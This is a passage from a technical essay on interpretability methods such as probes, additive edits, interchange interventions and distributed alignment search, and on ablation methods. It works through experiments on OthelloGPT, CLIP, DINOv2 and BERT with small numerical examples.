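Even in the full model, the successful edits don't show that OthelloGPT computes legal moves only from its board representation. From about the middle of a game, it had often computed the legal moves by an earlier layer than the one at which probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has simpler circuits for the endgame, when most empty squares are legal moves anyway. Editing the board representation still cut the errors there from 1.99 to 0.11, so an edit can control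 the output even where the model may have another way to compute it.

### Classifying well and moving between classes

A probe's weights are chosen to separate two classes, and the direction that separates them best may not be the one along which they differ. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) raised this problem for brain recordings, where researchers had been treating classifier weights as maps of the brain areas involved. Its two-dimensional example also applies to tokens.

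Suppose a token has two numbers. Its average is (−1.5, 0) when a pair of objects matches and (1.5, 0) when the pair differs, so the second number has the same average in both classes. Within each class, the first number has a variance of 1.02 and the second 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. When noise pushes the first number up, the second therefore tends to go down. A good probe uses the second number to cancel the noise in the first. The best weights multiply the difference between the averages by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

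$$\begin{pmatrix}1.02 & -0.30\\ -0.30 & 0.15\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}7.1\\14.3\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second number gets twice the weight of the first, although on its own it doesn't help predict the judgment. The weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92 with the correct label, up from 0.83 for the first number alone.

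Now consider an edit that tries to turn an average "same" token into a "different" one.

| Vector added | Token afterwards | Probe's weighted sum | First number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1.5, 0) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.6 × probe weights (1, 2) | (−0.9, 1.2) | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| Difference of averages (3, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 × probe weights (1, 2) | (1.5, 6) | 13.5 | 1.5 |

After the smaller edit along the probe's weights, the probe's output is typical of a "different" token. But a later layer that uses only the first number still receives a negative value, so the network's answer stays the same. Increasing the scale corrects the first number but pushes the second to 6, about 15 standard deviations from its average. Adding the difference between the class averages moves the token exactly to the centre of the other class.

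Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for converting weights $w$ into the corresponding direction of variation, which they call an activation pattern:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot h)},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the tokens, with both classes together. In the example, $\Sigma_h w$ is (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0) and the variance is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0). This is the direction from one class average to the other, which a researcher can also find by subtracting the averages, without training a probe.

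Adding the difference of averages isn't always better than adding the probe's weights. The difference includes everything that differs on average between the two classes, so if the images with non-matching pairs were also darker, the edit would also shift the tokens toward encoding a darker image. A later layer receives the same noise as the probe and may have learned similar weights. An edit along the probe's weights would then work well. When both edits change the model's answer, the result depends less on how the researcher found the direction.

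### Flipping one pair's judgment

Lepori and colleagues applied an additive edit to RMTS, the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. They trained a linear probe at each layer to read from a pair's tokens whether its two objects matched. They added the probe's "different" row to the tokens of a matching pair's objects to make the pair non-matching, and for the reverse change they would add the "same" row. They did not rescale the rows, so $\alpha$ was 1. The edit counted as successful if the network answered as though that pair's relation had changed.

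In the CLIP model, the probe's accuracy reached its maximum at layer 5 and stayed there in all later layers. The edit also worked reliably at layer 5, but its success dropped sharply in later layers. As a control, Lepori and colleagues added the direction that agreed with the pair's existing relation, such as the "same" direction for a pair that already matched. This had little effect at any layer, so disturbing the tokens with a vector from the probe was not enough by itself to flip the answer.

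Lepori and colleagues conclude that, at least at layer 5, CLIP has one direction for "same" and one for "different" that work regardless of what the objects look like. The edit also worked in a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches and, extremely well, in DINOv2.

The edit worked much less well in the DINO, MAE and supervised ImageNet models. Halving or doubling the added vector made little difference in DINO and the supervised model. Lepori and colleagues infer that these models lack a single representation of each relation that is independent of the objects' appearance. This is plausible, but the failed edits are weak evidence for it, because the models might encode the judgment in tokens outside the pair, spread its computation over several layers, or use a direction that differs from the probe's weights in the way Haufe and colleagues describe. Repeating the edit with the difference between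 class averages would be an easy way to test the last possibility.

### Why the edit fails in later layers

After layer 5, the probe can still decode the judgment from the pair's tokens, but changing those tokens no longer changes the answer. This is unsurprising, since information can remain in the residual stream after the network stops using it.

One explanation is that the edit comes after later layers have used each pair's judgment to compare the two pairs and stored the result. This is consistent with attention between the pairs peaking after attention within them.

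The judgment may also have moved to other tokens. Lepori and colleagues take the object tokens' attention to the background in later layers as a sign of this. But a token receives information from the tokens it attends to, so their measurement suggests that information moves from the background to the object tokens. The background tokens or the summary token would have to attend to the object tokens for the judgment to move the other way, and the measurement doesn't cover that.

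Finally, the model may hold several copies of the judgment, so that changing one would leave enough others to preserve the answer. Nanda and colleagues found something similar in OthelloGPT, which changed its predictions only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that the model may still use information from earlier layers, or that later layers may undo the edit. The RMTS edit did not need to be repeated across layers when made at layer 5, but it might at layer 8.

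A researcher could distinguish these explanations by finding other tokens that encode the judgment at a later layer and editing them too.

| Explanation | Edit the pair's tokens | Edit the other tokens | Edit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network has already used the judgment | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The judgment has moved | Fails | Works | Works |
| Several copies remain | Fails | Fails | Works |

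An unscaled edit can have less effect in later layers even if the network still uses the judgment there, because the edit may be smaller relative to the tokens. If the tokens in a later layer are twice as large, a probe can produce the same weighted sum with weights half as large. Adding those weights without rescaling then changes the token by a quarter as much, relative to its size. Trying larger values of $\alpha$ in CLIP's later layers would show whether this explains some of the drop.

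The timing of attention favours the explanation that the network has already used the judgment. But a copy of the judgment could still be active elsewhere, even if the network no longer needs the one in these tokens.

### What the direction could mean

The successful edit at layer 5 shows that adding the direction changes the network's answer. This could be because the direction means "this pair differs", as Lepori and colleagues propose. It might instead push the network towards answering "different", or make one of the objects look changed so that a later comparison yields a mismatch. The task can be used to test these possibilities because the correct answer also depends on the other pair.

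If the "different" direction represents "this pair differs" and the "same" direction represents "this pair matches", every edit should reverse the answer. When both pairs match, adding the "different" direction to one should change the answer from "same" to "different". When only the edited pair matches, adding that direction should change the answer from "different" to "same", because neither pair would then match. The same vector should therefore have opposite effects on the answer, depending on whether the other pair matches.

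If the directions instead mean "answer different" and "answer same", the other pair does not influence the effect. An edit works only when it pushes towards the opposite of the original answer.

If the "different" direction makes an object look changed, adding it should break the match in any matching pair. Adding the "same" direction should fail on non-matching pairs, because removing that appearance of change can't make a red star and a blue circle identical. The table gives the answer each hypothesis predicts after the edit.

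| Edited pair | Other pair | Original answer | Direction added | "This pair differs" | "Answer different" | "One object looks changed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Same | Different | Different | Different | Same | Different | Same |
| Different | Same | Different | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Different | Different | Same | Same | Different | Same | Same |
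| **Share of answers reversed** | | | | **100%** | **50%** | **50%** |

The percentages assume that the four combinations are equally common, as they are in the task. All the hypotheses predict the same result in the first row, so an experiment that used only images with two matching pairs could not tell them apart. The second row distinguishes a judgment about the pair from a push on the answer, and the third distinguishes a judgment about the pair from a change in an object's appearance.

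Lepori and colleagues report one success rate per layer, without breaking it down by combination. A pooled rate close to 100% would still rule out either alternative as the whole explanation, because neither can exceed 50%. An intermediate rate would be harder to interpret. If the direction acted as a judgment about the pair in half the images and only pushed the answer in the other half, the pooled rate would be 75%. A mixture of the pair judgment and a changed object would also give 75%, but the failures would be in different rows.

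The control helps distinguish whether the direction means "this pair matches" or "answer same". Suppose the researcher adds "same" to a pair that already matches while the other pair does not. If the direction means "this pair matches", the answer should stay "different". If it means "answer same", the answer should change to "same", and the control would succeed in half of the images. The control had little effect in any layer, which is good evidence against the "answer same" explanation, even without separate results for each combination.

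The probe's accuracy is also evidence that the direction doesn't encode only the final answer. If it did, the probe would have performed at chance, because the answer alone isn't enough to determine whether a given pair matches, but the probe's accuracy was at its ceiling.

The control also rules out that any disturbance makes an object look changed, since adding "same" to a matching pair would then break the match. It doesn't rule out that the "different" direction makes objects look less alike and the "same" direction makes them look more alike. The edit could then succeed in all four rows even if the tokens contained no judgment about the pair.

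This could happen if a later layer compares objects by multiplying their colour scores, which were 3 for red and −3 for blue in the earlier example. For a red and a blue object, the product is −9, which indicates a mismatch. Adding 6 to both scores gives 9 and 3, whose product is 27, so the objects appear to match. Subtracting 3 from the scores of two red objects reduces both to 0 and removes the evidence of a match, but subtracting 3 from the scores of two blue objects gives −6 and −6, which still match.

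Adding a probe's direction should change the judgment about equally often for all pairs of objects if the direction represents the relation between them, but its success should depend on which objects are in the pair if it instead changes how their appearance is represented. Researchers could test this by reporting the success rate separately by shape and colour, or by training the probe on some shapes and colours and using its direction to edit pairs made from the others. They could also check that probes for each object's shape and colour give the same readings before and after the edit.

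The reliable success at layer 5 and the failure of the control support the interpretation of Lepori and colleagues better than the alternatives. Breaking down the results by combination would strengthen the case, and it would require only a separate count of the existing results, not new runs of the network.

### Directions without limits or regions with edges

Adding $\alpha d$ treats a concept as a direction in which a token can move indefinitely, so that doubling $\alpha$ doubles the amount of the concept. Fel and colleagues question this assumption for DINOv2. They first described its tokens in the usual way, as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary of nearly perpendicular ones. A dictionary of 32,000 directions, with at most eight active per token, reconstructed more than 88% of the variation in the tokens.

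However, many of the directions were more similar to one another than this description predicts, and those used for the same task tended to cluster. Fel and colleagues therefore propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It holds that a token is the sum of points from several bounded regions. Each region consists of all the weighted averages of a set of landmark vectors:

$$x = \sum_{i} \sum_{j} z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1.$$

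Here $a_{ij}$ is landmark $j$ of region $i$, and only a few regions contribute to each token. The token for a patch of a rabbit might be the sum of a point near the "rabbit" landmark in an animal region, a point near "left" in a position region and a point near "foreground" in a depth region. The set of all such sums is the Minkowski sum of the regions.

Attention provides a reason to expect this structure. Each attention head computes a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, so its output lies within their convex hull. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads. This argument holds for the output of one attention layer, but a token in the residual stream also contains contributions from MLPs and earlier layers, which may not stay within the same boundaries.

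The evidence from DINOv2's tokens is preliminary. About ten landmarks per image reconstructed the tokens at least as well as the large dictionary, and the landmarks' weights fell into groups, as the hypothesis predicts. Fel and colleagues also found that straight lines between tokens left the area occupied by real tokens, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. That result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex regions contains every straight line between its points. It is easier to explain if real tokens, which each use only a few regions, fill only part of the sum.

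If concepts are bounded regions, there is a limit to how far an additive edit can usefully go. Suppose real tokens have colour scores between −3 for blue and 3 for red. Adding 6 to a blue token takes it to the red landmark. Adding 12 takes it to 9, which on the usual view is a very strong red but on the Minkowski view is outside the range the network produces from images. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why strengthening an edit often stops helping and sometimes reverses the effect. They have not tested the explanation by editing DINOv2.

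A safer edit would move each token only as far as the target requires. With $u$ as the direction scaled to length 1 and $m$ as the average score of the target class along it, the edit is

$$h' = h + (m - u \cdot h)\,u.$$

If the target score is 3, a token at −3 would move by 6 and a token at 2 would move by 1. Adding a fixed vector that raises every score by 6 would push the second token to 8. Moving each token only as far as the target limits its score along one direction, but the resulting token may still be unnatural because other directions may need to change as well.

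The success of additive edits in DINOv2 is compatible with bounded regions, because a short enough straight step can reach another part of a region. To look for an edge, a researcher would have to try many values of $\alpha$ and record the network's score for each answer. The success rate alone would not reveal an edge, because it levels off once every answer has flipped, whether or not the representation is bounded.

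## Swapping one property between objects

An additive edit requires the researcher to choose how far to move the token. An interchange intervention avoids this choice by taking the new value from a second image. To make a red circle blue, the researcher runs the same network on an image of a blue object and copies that object's colour value into the circle's representation.

### From the whole token to part of it

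The simplest interchange is whole-state patching, which replaces the entire base token with the source token. The experiment therefore shows whether the token matters, but not which of its contents matter. Choosing the images carefully can narrow this down. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, the two patched regions held squares of the same colour, so the patch could change information about their order but not their colour.

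Another way to narrow it down is to copy only part of the token. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, write this kind of swap as

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + PP^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The columns of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Multiplying by $P^\top$ gives the difference between the source and the base along each column, and multiplying by $P$ turns those differences back into a vector. If $P$ has as many columns as the token vector has entries, the formula becomes whole-state patching.

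With the two-number tokens from the earlier table, take the red circle (5, 0) as the base and the blue square (−5, 0) as the source. The colour direction is (0.6, 0.8), so

$$PP^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad PP^\top\begin{pmatrix}-10\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-3.6\\-4.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding this to the base gives (1.4, −4.8), which is the token for a blue circle. The colour score changes from 3 to −3, and the shape score stays at −4.

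| What the researcher copies | Token afterwards | Object |
|---|---|---|
| The whole token | (−5, 0) | Blue square |
| The colour direction | (1.4, −4.8) | Blue circle |
| The shape direction | (−1.4, 4.8) | Red square |
| The first number | (−5, 0) | Blue square |
| The second number | (5, 0) | Red circle |

Copying a single number either moves both properties or moves nothing, because each number mixes colour with shape. Geiger and colleagues found the same problem in their small network for the symbolic version of RMTS. When they looked for the two equality judgments in groups of individual units, at most 73% of swaps gave the predicted answer, compared with up to 100% for learned directions.

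Swapping a property along a single direction uses the same formula as the earlier edit that moves a token to a target score, with the source's score as the target. The swapped colour value and the rest of the token both come from real images, but the network may never have produced that combination.

### Counting successful swaps

As a formula, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's answer after swap } i = \text{causal model's answer after swap } i\big].$$

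If the network gives the predicted answer after 184 of 200 swaps, the IIA is 92%.

The score of a useless swap depends on the pairs. Lepori and colleagues built theirs so that every successful swap reverses the answer, so an edit with no effect scores about 0% and one that randomises the answer scores 50%. In other experiments, many of the answers expected after a successful swap match the original ones, so an edit with no effect can score well.

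In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by replacing the learned directions with random ones. They studied how Alpaca, a language model, judges whether a price lies between two limits. For the hypothesis that Alpaca compares the price with each limit separately, IIA was at or above the model's own accuracy of 85%, while random directions scored about 50%. For a rival hypothesis, that Alpaca measures the price's distance from the midpoint between the limits, IIA peaked at about 72%, but random directions scored about 60%.

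### Learning which part to copy

In the two-number example, the colour direction was known. In a real token, distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the subspace by trying swaps and adjusting the directions until the answers come out as predicted. The procedure has four steps:

1. State the causal model and choose a variable in it, such as the colour of the left-hand object.
2. Build pairs of base and source images, and use the causal model to work out the answer that each swap should produce.
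3. Learn a rotation of the token and a mask that selects some of the rotated numbers. The network's own weights stay frozen.
4. Fix the subspace and measure IIA on new pairs.

The rotation $R$ re-expresses the token along new directions, and the mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each of them. During training, the swap is

$$h' = R^\top\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m\odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

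where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose the rotation has found the colour and shape directions. The red circle then becomes (3, −4), and the blue square becomes (−3, 4). A mask of (1, 0) combines them into (−3, −4), and rotating back gives (1.4, −4.8), the blue circle. A mask of (0.5, 0) would give a colour score of 0, halfway between red and blue. Training allows such blends because gradient descent needs something it can adjust gradually, but it slowly pushes every mask value towards 0 or 1. The test uses only 0s and 1s, so each direction comes entirely from the base or entirely from the source.

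After each trial swap, the remaining layers run and the loss measures how much probability the network gives to the predicted answer. Gradient descent then changes $R$ and $m$ to increase that probability. The directions outside the mask keep their base values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as assigning a subspace to each variable in the causal model and leaving another for activity irrelevant to the behaviour.

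The first version of DAS had no mask, so researchers had to choose the size of the subspace themselves. As Wu and colleagues point out, a token with 1,024 numbers would in principle need a separate search for every size from 1 to 1,024. Their mask learns the size but selects a block of neighbouring directions. Lepori and colleagues let the mask select any directions and added a penalty that favours small subspaces. They ran a separate search for each property at each layer. Each search made 20 passes through 2,000 pairs of images. Covering all the layers of one model took about 250 hours on a graphics processor.

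### What DAS optimises and a probe does not

Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a probe is fitted to the network's states, whereas DAS is fitted to the effect of the intervention. The colour probe is trained on tokens and colour labels, without the later layers. The DAS training objective improves only when the later layers respond as predicted.

The results can differ, as in the earlier example from Haufe and colleagues. An edit along the best probe's direction, (1, 2), raised the first number of a "same" token only from −1.5 to −0.9, which was not enough to change the answer of a later layer that used only this number.

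Suppose DAS starts from that same direction. If the direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the first axis, the swap changes the first number to

$$-1.5 + 3\cos^2\theta.$$

For the probe's direction, $\theta$ is about 63°, which gives −0.9. The value rises as DAS rotates the direction towards the first axis, becoming positive below 45° and reaching 1.5 at 0°. DAS therefore finds the direction that the later layer uses, although the probe's direction separates the classes better.

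The drawback is that DAS optimises its rotation for the same effect it then measures. A rotation of a 768-number token has 294,528 free parameters, compared with 769 for a yes-or-no linear probe, so a good score on the training pairs is unsurprising. Testing on new pairs guards against memorisation, but it doesn't address the objection that such a flexible search can create the success it measures.

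A failed search also does not prove that the network lacks such a variable, because gradient descent may have missed it or it may lie in tokens that the researcher did not edit. Wu and colleagues ran each search from three random starting points and reported the best result, because a search can get stuck.

### Swapping shape and colour

Lepori and colleagues used DAS to make the swaps they had designed for discrimination and RMTS, such as copying brown from a triangle into an orange star beside a brown star.

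Lepori and colleagues used the same learned subspace for all four of an object's patches. During training, they also shuffled the source object's patches, so the base object's top-right patch might receive information from the source object's bottom-left patch. Shuffling makes little difference to colour, which is much the same in every patch. But a star's top-right patch contains a different piece of outline from its bottom-left patch. If the shape subspace held only these local pieces, shuffling would produce a jumbled shape that matched nothing. The search therefore has to find directions in which each patch represents the shape of the whole object.

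Lepori and colleagues copied each patch to the matching position, which is an easier test than shuffling the patches because a subspace with some purely local information could still pass. Repeating the tests with shuffled patches would show how much information about the whole shape each patch holds.

In the CLIP model, the swaps worked in the early layers for both properties and in both tasks. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the model stores shape and colour in separate subspaces, so either can change without disturbing the other. From layer 5, swaps in the discrimination task performed at chance or worse. The model has probably begun comparing the objects by then, since attention between them increases steadily through the early layers, and changing a colour after that comparison would be too late to affect it.

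The swaps also worked well in DINOv2, but less well in the DINO, MAE and supervised models and in the network trained from scratch. The MAE model still classifies 98.0% of the discrimination images correctly, so a model can evidently do this task well without storing shape and colour in a form that these swaps can separate, at least in the objects' own tokens.

Lepori and colleagues learned the shape and colour subspaces in separate searches, so the two subspaces need not be perpendicular and could even overlap. In the original DAS experiments, Geiger and colleagues learned perpendicular subspaces for two variables in a single search. Measuring the angles between the learned subspaces in CLIP would show how separately the model represents shape and colour.

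### Copying from the wrong object

As a control, Lepori and colleagues copied from the other object in the source image. In the example above, the source contains a brown triangle and a green one. Copying from the green triangle should turn the orange star green. It still wouldn't match the brown star, so the answer should remain "different". If the answer changed to "same", the copied information could not have been the chosen object's colour.

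When the swap should turn "same" into "different", the wrong object works as well as the right one, because the two source objects match. If swaps worked perfectly, the control would therefore score 100% in this direction and 0% in the other, an average of 50% when the two are equally common. Lepori and colleagues found that the control never did better than chance.

The swap's success depends on which object the researcher copies from, and the information it moves is local to that object. If every object token carried the same summary of the source image, copying from the wrong object would have worked as well as copying from the right one. The control would also have succeeded if any disturbance of the subspace changed "different" to "same".

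But the control only tests which object the information came from. The edited token could still affect the answer through an unusual route, so the control can't show that the network normally uses this subspace to judge colour.

### Checking that the other property stays the same

A colour swap should change an object's colour but not its shape. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language models, scores these two requirements separately. "Cause" is how often copying a feature changes the target property to the source's value. "Iso", short for isolation, is how often the model's answers about other properties stay the same. For example, if a researcher copies the continent from Tokyo into Paris, the model should output Asia as the continent of Paris but still output French as its language.

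In the language model Llama 2, whole-state patching scored 40.5% on the average of Cause and Iso for cities, people and other items not used in the search. A probe-based method scored 48.8%, DAS 56.5%, and a version of DAS that also trains for isolation 60.1%. Ordinary DAS often changed other properties along with its target. In one case, swapping the subspace for a city's continent also changed the city's time zone 62% of the time. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

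The colour swaps of Lepori and colleagues test both requirements together only when they turn "different" into "same". When they turn "same" into "different", any shape information transferred along with the colour helps the swap succeed. The average over both directions may therefore hide poor isolation of colour from shape, which separate scores would reveal.

Isolation can also be tested directly by copying the colour of a red circle in the source image into the star in a base image that contains a red star and a red circle. All three objects are red, so the answer should stay "different". If the intervention also copies shape, the star becomes more like a circle and the answer may change to "same".

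### Why the RMTS scores level off at about 50%

In RMTS, the swaps also stop working well in the deeper layers, but the score stays near 50%, so something must still be changing the output. If the edit had lost its effect, the score would have fallen towards 0%, because every RMTS swap should reverse the answer.

One explanation is the shortcut described earlier, in which the swap copies the source image's answer. DAS scores a direction that carries the answer the same as one that carries a colour when both lead to the same output.

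The edit might instead always push the network towards one answer. Half of the RMTS swaps should turn "same" into "different", so an edit that always produced "different" would also score 50%. The two explanations predict different failures. An edit that copies the source's answer would fail exactly when the source and base have the same answer, whereas one that always produces "different" would fail exactly when the base is labelled "different".

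### Invented colours and shapes

The swaps show that the later layers respond to the colours and shapes of real objects. Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the comparison works for properties the network has never encountered. If the comparison is abstract, the network should classify two copies of an arbitrary "colour" as the same, even if no object has that colour.

They used the subspaces that DAS had found but put invented vectors into both objects. To turn "different" into "same", they took two objects that differed in one property and gave both the same vector for that property. To turn "same" into "different", they gave two matching objects different vectors. They made the vectors in four ways.

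| Invented vector | How they made it | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Add the vectors of two real objects | Best results |
| Average | Average the vectors of two real objects | Some success |
| Sampled | Draw each number separately, with the mean and spread found in real objects | Limited success |
| Random | Draw each number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | No success |

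All of them did best at layers 2 and 3, before the network starts comparing objects. DINOv2 gave similar results. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the comparison is partly abstract. It works for sums and some averages that match no object in the images, so it doesn't rely on a memorised list of colours, but it doesn't work for arbitrary vectors.

Sums do surprisingly better than averages. An average of two colour vectors lies between them, where one might expect to find a plausible colour, while a sum can lie well outside the normal range. Part of the reason may be that sums are farther apart. Two independently chosen sums are typically 1.4 times as far apart as two real vectors, and two averages only 0.7 times. To change its answer from "same" to "different", the network must detect a difference between the objects, which is easier if their vectors are far apart. Distance would not help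 change "different" to "same", because both objects then receive the same vector, so scoring the two directions separately would test this explanation.

The sampled and random vectors may also have failed because Lepori and colleagues put the same vector into all four of an object's patches. Real objects don't produce four identical patches, and the later layers may respond badly to them whatever the vector contains. For sums and averages, they combined the source objects patch by patch, so each patch received its own vector.

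Sampling each number separately also destroys the relations between the numbers. Suppose the subspace has two dimensions and the real colours lie along a diagonal, at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Sampling could produce (1, 3), which has normal values in both dimensions but lies off the diagonal. A later layer that reads only position along the diagonal would treat (1, 3) and (2, 2) as the same colour. The network could therefore fail to distinguish them even if it had a general way to compare colours.

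For these reasons, I put more weight on the success of the sums than on the failure of the random vectors. A comparison can work for any possible colour without working for every vector.

### Separable properties and generalisation

If a model stores colour separately from shape, it should be more accurate on combinations it wasn't trained on. To test this, Lepori and colleagues used the models they had fine-tuned on only 32 combinations. For each model, they averaged the best swap scores for shape and colour and compared the result with the model's accuracy on ordinary test images, unseen combinations, and new shapes and colours. Models with higher averages were more accurate on all three.

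This is a correlation over at most six pretraining conditions, and fewer for RMTS, where the network trained from scratch was left out because it never performed above chance. The models also differ in the amount and kind of pretraining, so CLIP's training on 400 million images may explain both its separable properties and its good generalisation, without either causing the other.

The swap score and test accuracy on unseen combinations are also not fully independent, because the source images for the swaps included combinations absent from fine-tuning. A model that processes such objects badly will provide poor source tokens, so its swap score will be low for the same reason as its test accuracy. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation between the two is therefore not very surprising.

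Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) provide broader evidence in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. For many versions of CLIP, its relative SigLIP and the three generations of DINO, they measured how well the model's summary of an image could be rebuilt by adding one vector for each property. This works perfectly in the two-number example. The red circle (5, 0), for instance, is the sum of a "red" vector (1.8, 2.4) and a "circle" vector (3.2, −2.4). With 16 shapes and 16 colours, 32 vectors would be enough for all 256 objects.

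The real models fit this description only partly. After projection onto the directions relevant to the properties, the sums explained about 40% to 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% in a network with random weights. The vectors for different properties were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in the random network. On all three datasets in the main comparison, models that fit the description better also did better on unseen combinations.

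Uselis and colleagues measured how well linear probes generalise, training them on 10% of the combinations and testing them on others. They also prove that, for properties with two values and under idealised training conditions, such probes transfer perfectly and consistently if and only if the codes are additive and perpendicular. Some correlation between this structure and the probes' generalisation is therefore expected. Lepori and colleagues tested fewer models, but they measured the models' own answers, which bears more directly on whether separable properties help a network generalise.

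### Changing the training

Researchers can test whether separating properties improves performance by imposing the separation during training and comparing the results. Lepori and colleagues did this in networks without pretraining, using the two penalties described earlier, one for separating properties and one for staged attention.

The first penalty uses the errors of two probes at layer 3 to train both the probes and the network. One probe predicts shape from the first 384 numbers of each token, and the other predicts colour from the remaining 384. The second penalty encourages a few randomly chosen attention heads per layer to attend within objects in layers 3 to 5, between the two members of a pair in layers 6 and 7 and, for RMTS, between pairs in layers 8 and 9.

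In the discrimination task, the two penalties helped about equally on ordinary test images but not on unseen combinations, where the penalty for separating the properties raised accuracy from 75.9% to 86.1% and the penalty for staging the attention raised it to 92.3%. If separate storage were the main requirement for handling new combinations, the separation penalty should have helped more. Perhaps networks with staged attention learn to separate the properties by themselves. Repeating the swaps in those networks would show whether they do.

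On RMTS, which needs both penalties, test accuracy rose from 50.1% to 94.1% in the main results and to 91.4% in ablations that tested the parts of the staging penalty separately.

| Penalties | Test images | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Separate properties | 49.4% | 50.7% |
| All three attention stages | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Separate properties, attention within pairs | 85.6% | 68.7% |
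| Separate properties, attention within objects and between pairs | 49.9% | 50.5% |
| Separate properties, all three attention stages | 91.4% | 77.4% |

Separate properties and attention within pairs are both essential. Together they reach 85.6%, and no combination missing either one exceeds 61.3%. With only the first penalty, shape and colour were separated and the probes decoded them accurately, but the network's answers stayed at chance. It had not learned to compare the properties in the way the task requires.

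The separation penalty also trains the network on the shape and colour of every object, which the ordinary "same" and "different" labels do not provide. Some of the benefit may come from these extra labels. A comparison in which both probes read the whole token would provide the same labels without requiring separate halves.

These experiments are causal, but they change the training and measure the resulting network. A swap changes one state in a trained network and measures that network's answer, so it gives evidence about how the network uses that state. Neither result can replace the other, because CLIP might have learned RMTS with the help of separate properties and no longer depend on them, or it might depend on a mechanism that neither penalty encourages.

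## Removing a signal and measuring the damage

A swap tests whether changing a property in the representation changes the answer as predicted, while removal tests whether the network needs that information to perform its task. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a network classifies a tomato as ripe if its tokens encode red or if its stem is missing. Adding red to a green tomato's tokens changes the answer to "ripe", but erasing colour from the tokens of every photograph doesn't reduce accuracy if every ripe tomato has lost its stem. In RMTS, by contrast, erasing the judgment on one pair should reduce accuracy to chance, even though that judgment alone doesn't determine the answer.

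### Ways to remove information

| Method | What the later layers receive | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Zeros in place of the state | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | The state's average over many images | Whatever all images share |
| Resampling | The state from a random other image | Natural values, but for the wrong image |
| Shuffling across patches | Values from other patches of the same image | The image's set of values and their average |
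| Projection | The token without its part along chosen directions | Everything at right angles to those directions |

Projection is the most selective of these. It deletes the part of the token that a swap with the same $P$ would replace:

$$h' = h - PP^\top h.$$

In the two-number example, the red circle (5, 0) has a colour score of 3 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Projection turns it into (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). The blue circle (1.4, −4.8) ends at the same point, so later layers can't distinguish the two. The shape score of both circles is still −4.

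A score of zero is neutral here only because red and blue lie equally far on either side of it. If red objects scored 11 and blue ones 5, the neutral value would be 8, and projection would push a red object to 0, far beyond blue. Mean ablation could also miss the neutral value, because if most objects were blue, the average might be 6. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place such edits on a scale where +1 is the original value, 0 is neutral and −1 is the value for the opposite class. On this scale, projection gives the red object −2.7 and mean ablation gives it −0.7, so both edits make the object bluer instead of removing its colour.

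Shuffling and resampling use values that the network produces, but they change the state more than substituting the average does. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, point out that a resampled value typically differs from the original by about 1.4 times as much as the average does, because both the old and the new value vary. The same reasoning applies to shuffling. Shuffling has an advantage for research on grouping because it changes which patch holds which value without changing the values.

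### Erasing what a linear probe can read

Projecting out one probe's direction often leaves enough information for a new probe to succeed. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), therefore repeats the process. It trains a linear probe, projects out the directions the probe uses, and trains another probe on the result, stopping when a new probe is no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

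In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether the language model BERT needs grammatical information to predict words. They removed a property from the final vectors and measured the drop in accuracy. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions to measure the damage caused by any removal of that size. As a second control, they gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its output layer. If accuracy did not recover, the edit had probably removed other information too.

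| Property removed | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | With labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

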